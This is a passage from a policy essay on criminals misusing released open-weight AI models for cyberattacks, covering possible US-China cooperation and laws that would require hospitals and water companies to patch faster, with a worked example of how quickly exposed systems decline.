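The Chinese government could do more, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and the developer of GLM-5.2 are all in China. It also has a reason to act, since criminals can use a free model to attack Chinese companies as easily as American ones. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of the American and Chinese delegations to an unofficial dialogue, considers whether the two countries could cooperate against misuse by groups that neither controls. Any agreement would have to overcome China's interest in the success of its open-weight companies and each government's wish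 to keep offensive cyber capabilities for itself.

Legislators have much more control over how fast organisations in their own country repair their systems than over models that have already been released. California can't recall Kimi K3, but it could require hospitals and water companies to install serious security updates within a set time. In the earlier example, if the number of exposed systems halves every 2 months instead of every 12, the share still exposed after four months falls from 79% to 25%, whichever model the attackers use. The rule would help only where a fix exists, so governments would also have to pay for some of the work that volunteers like Stenberg now do.
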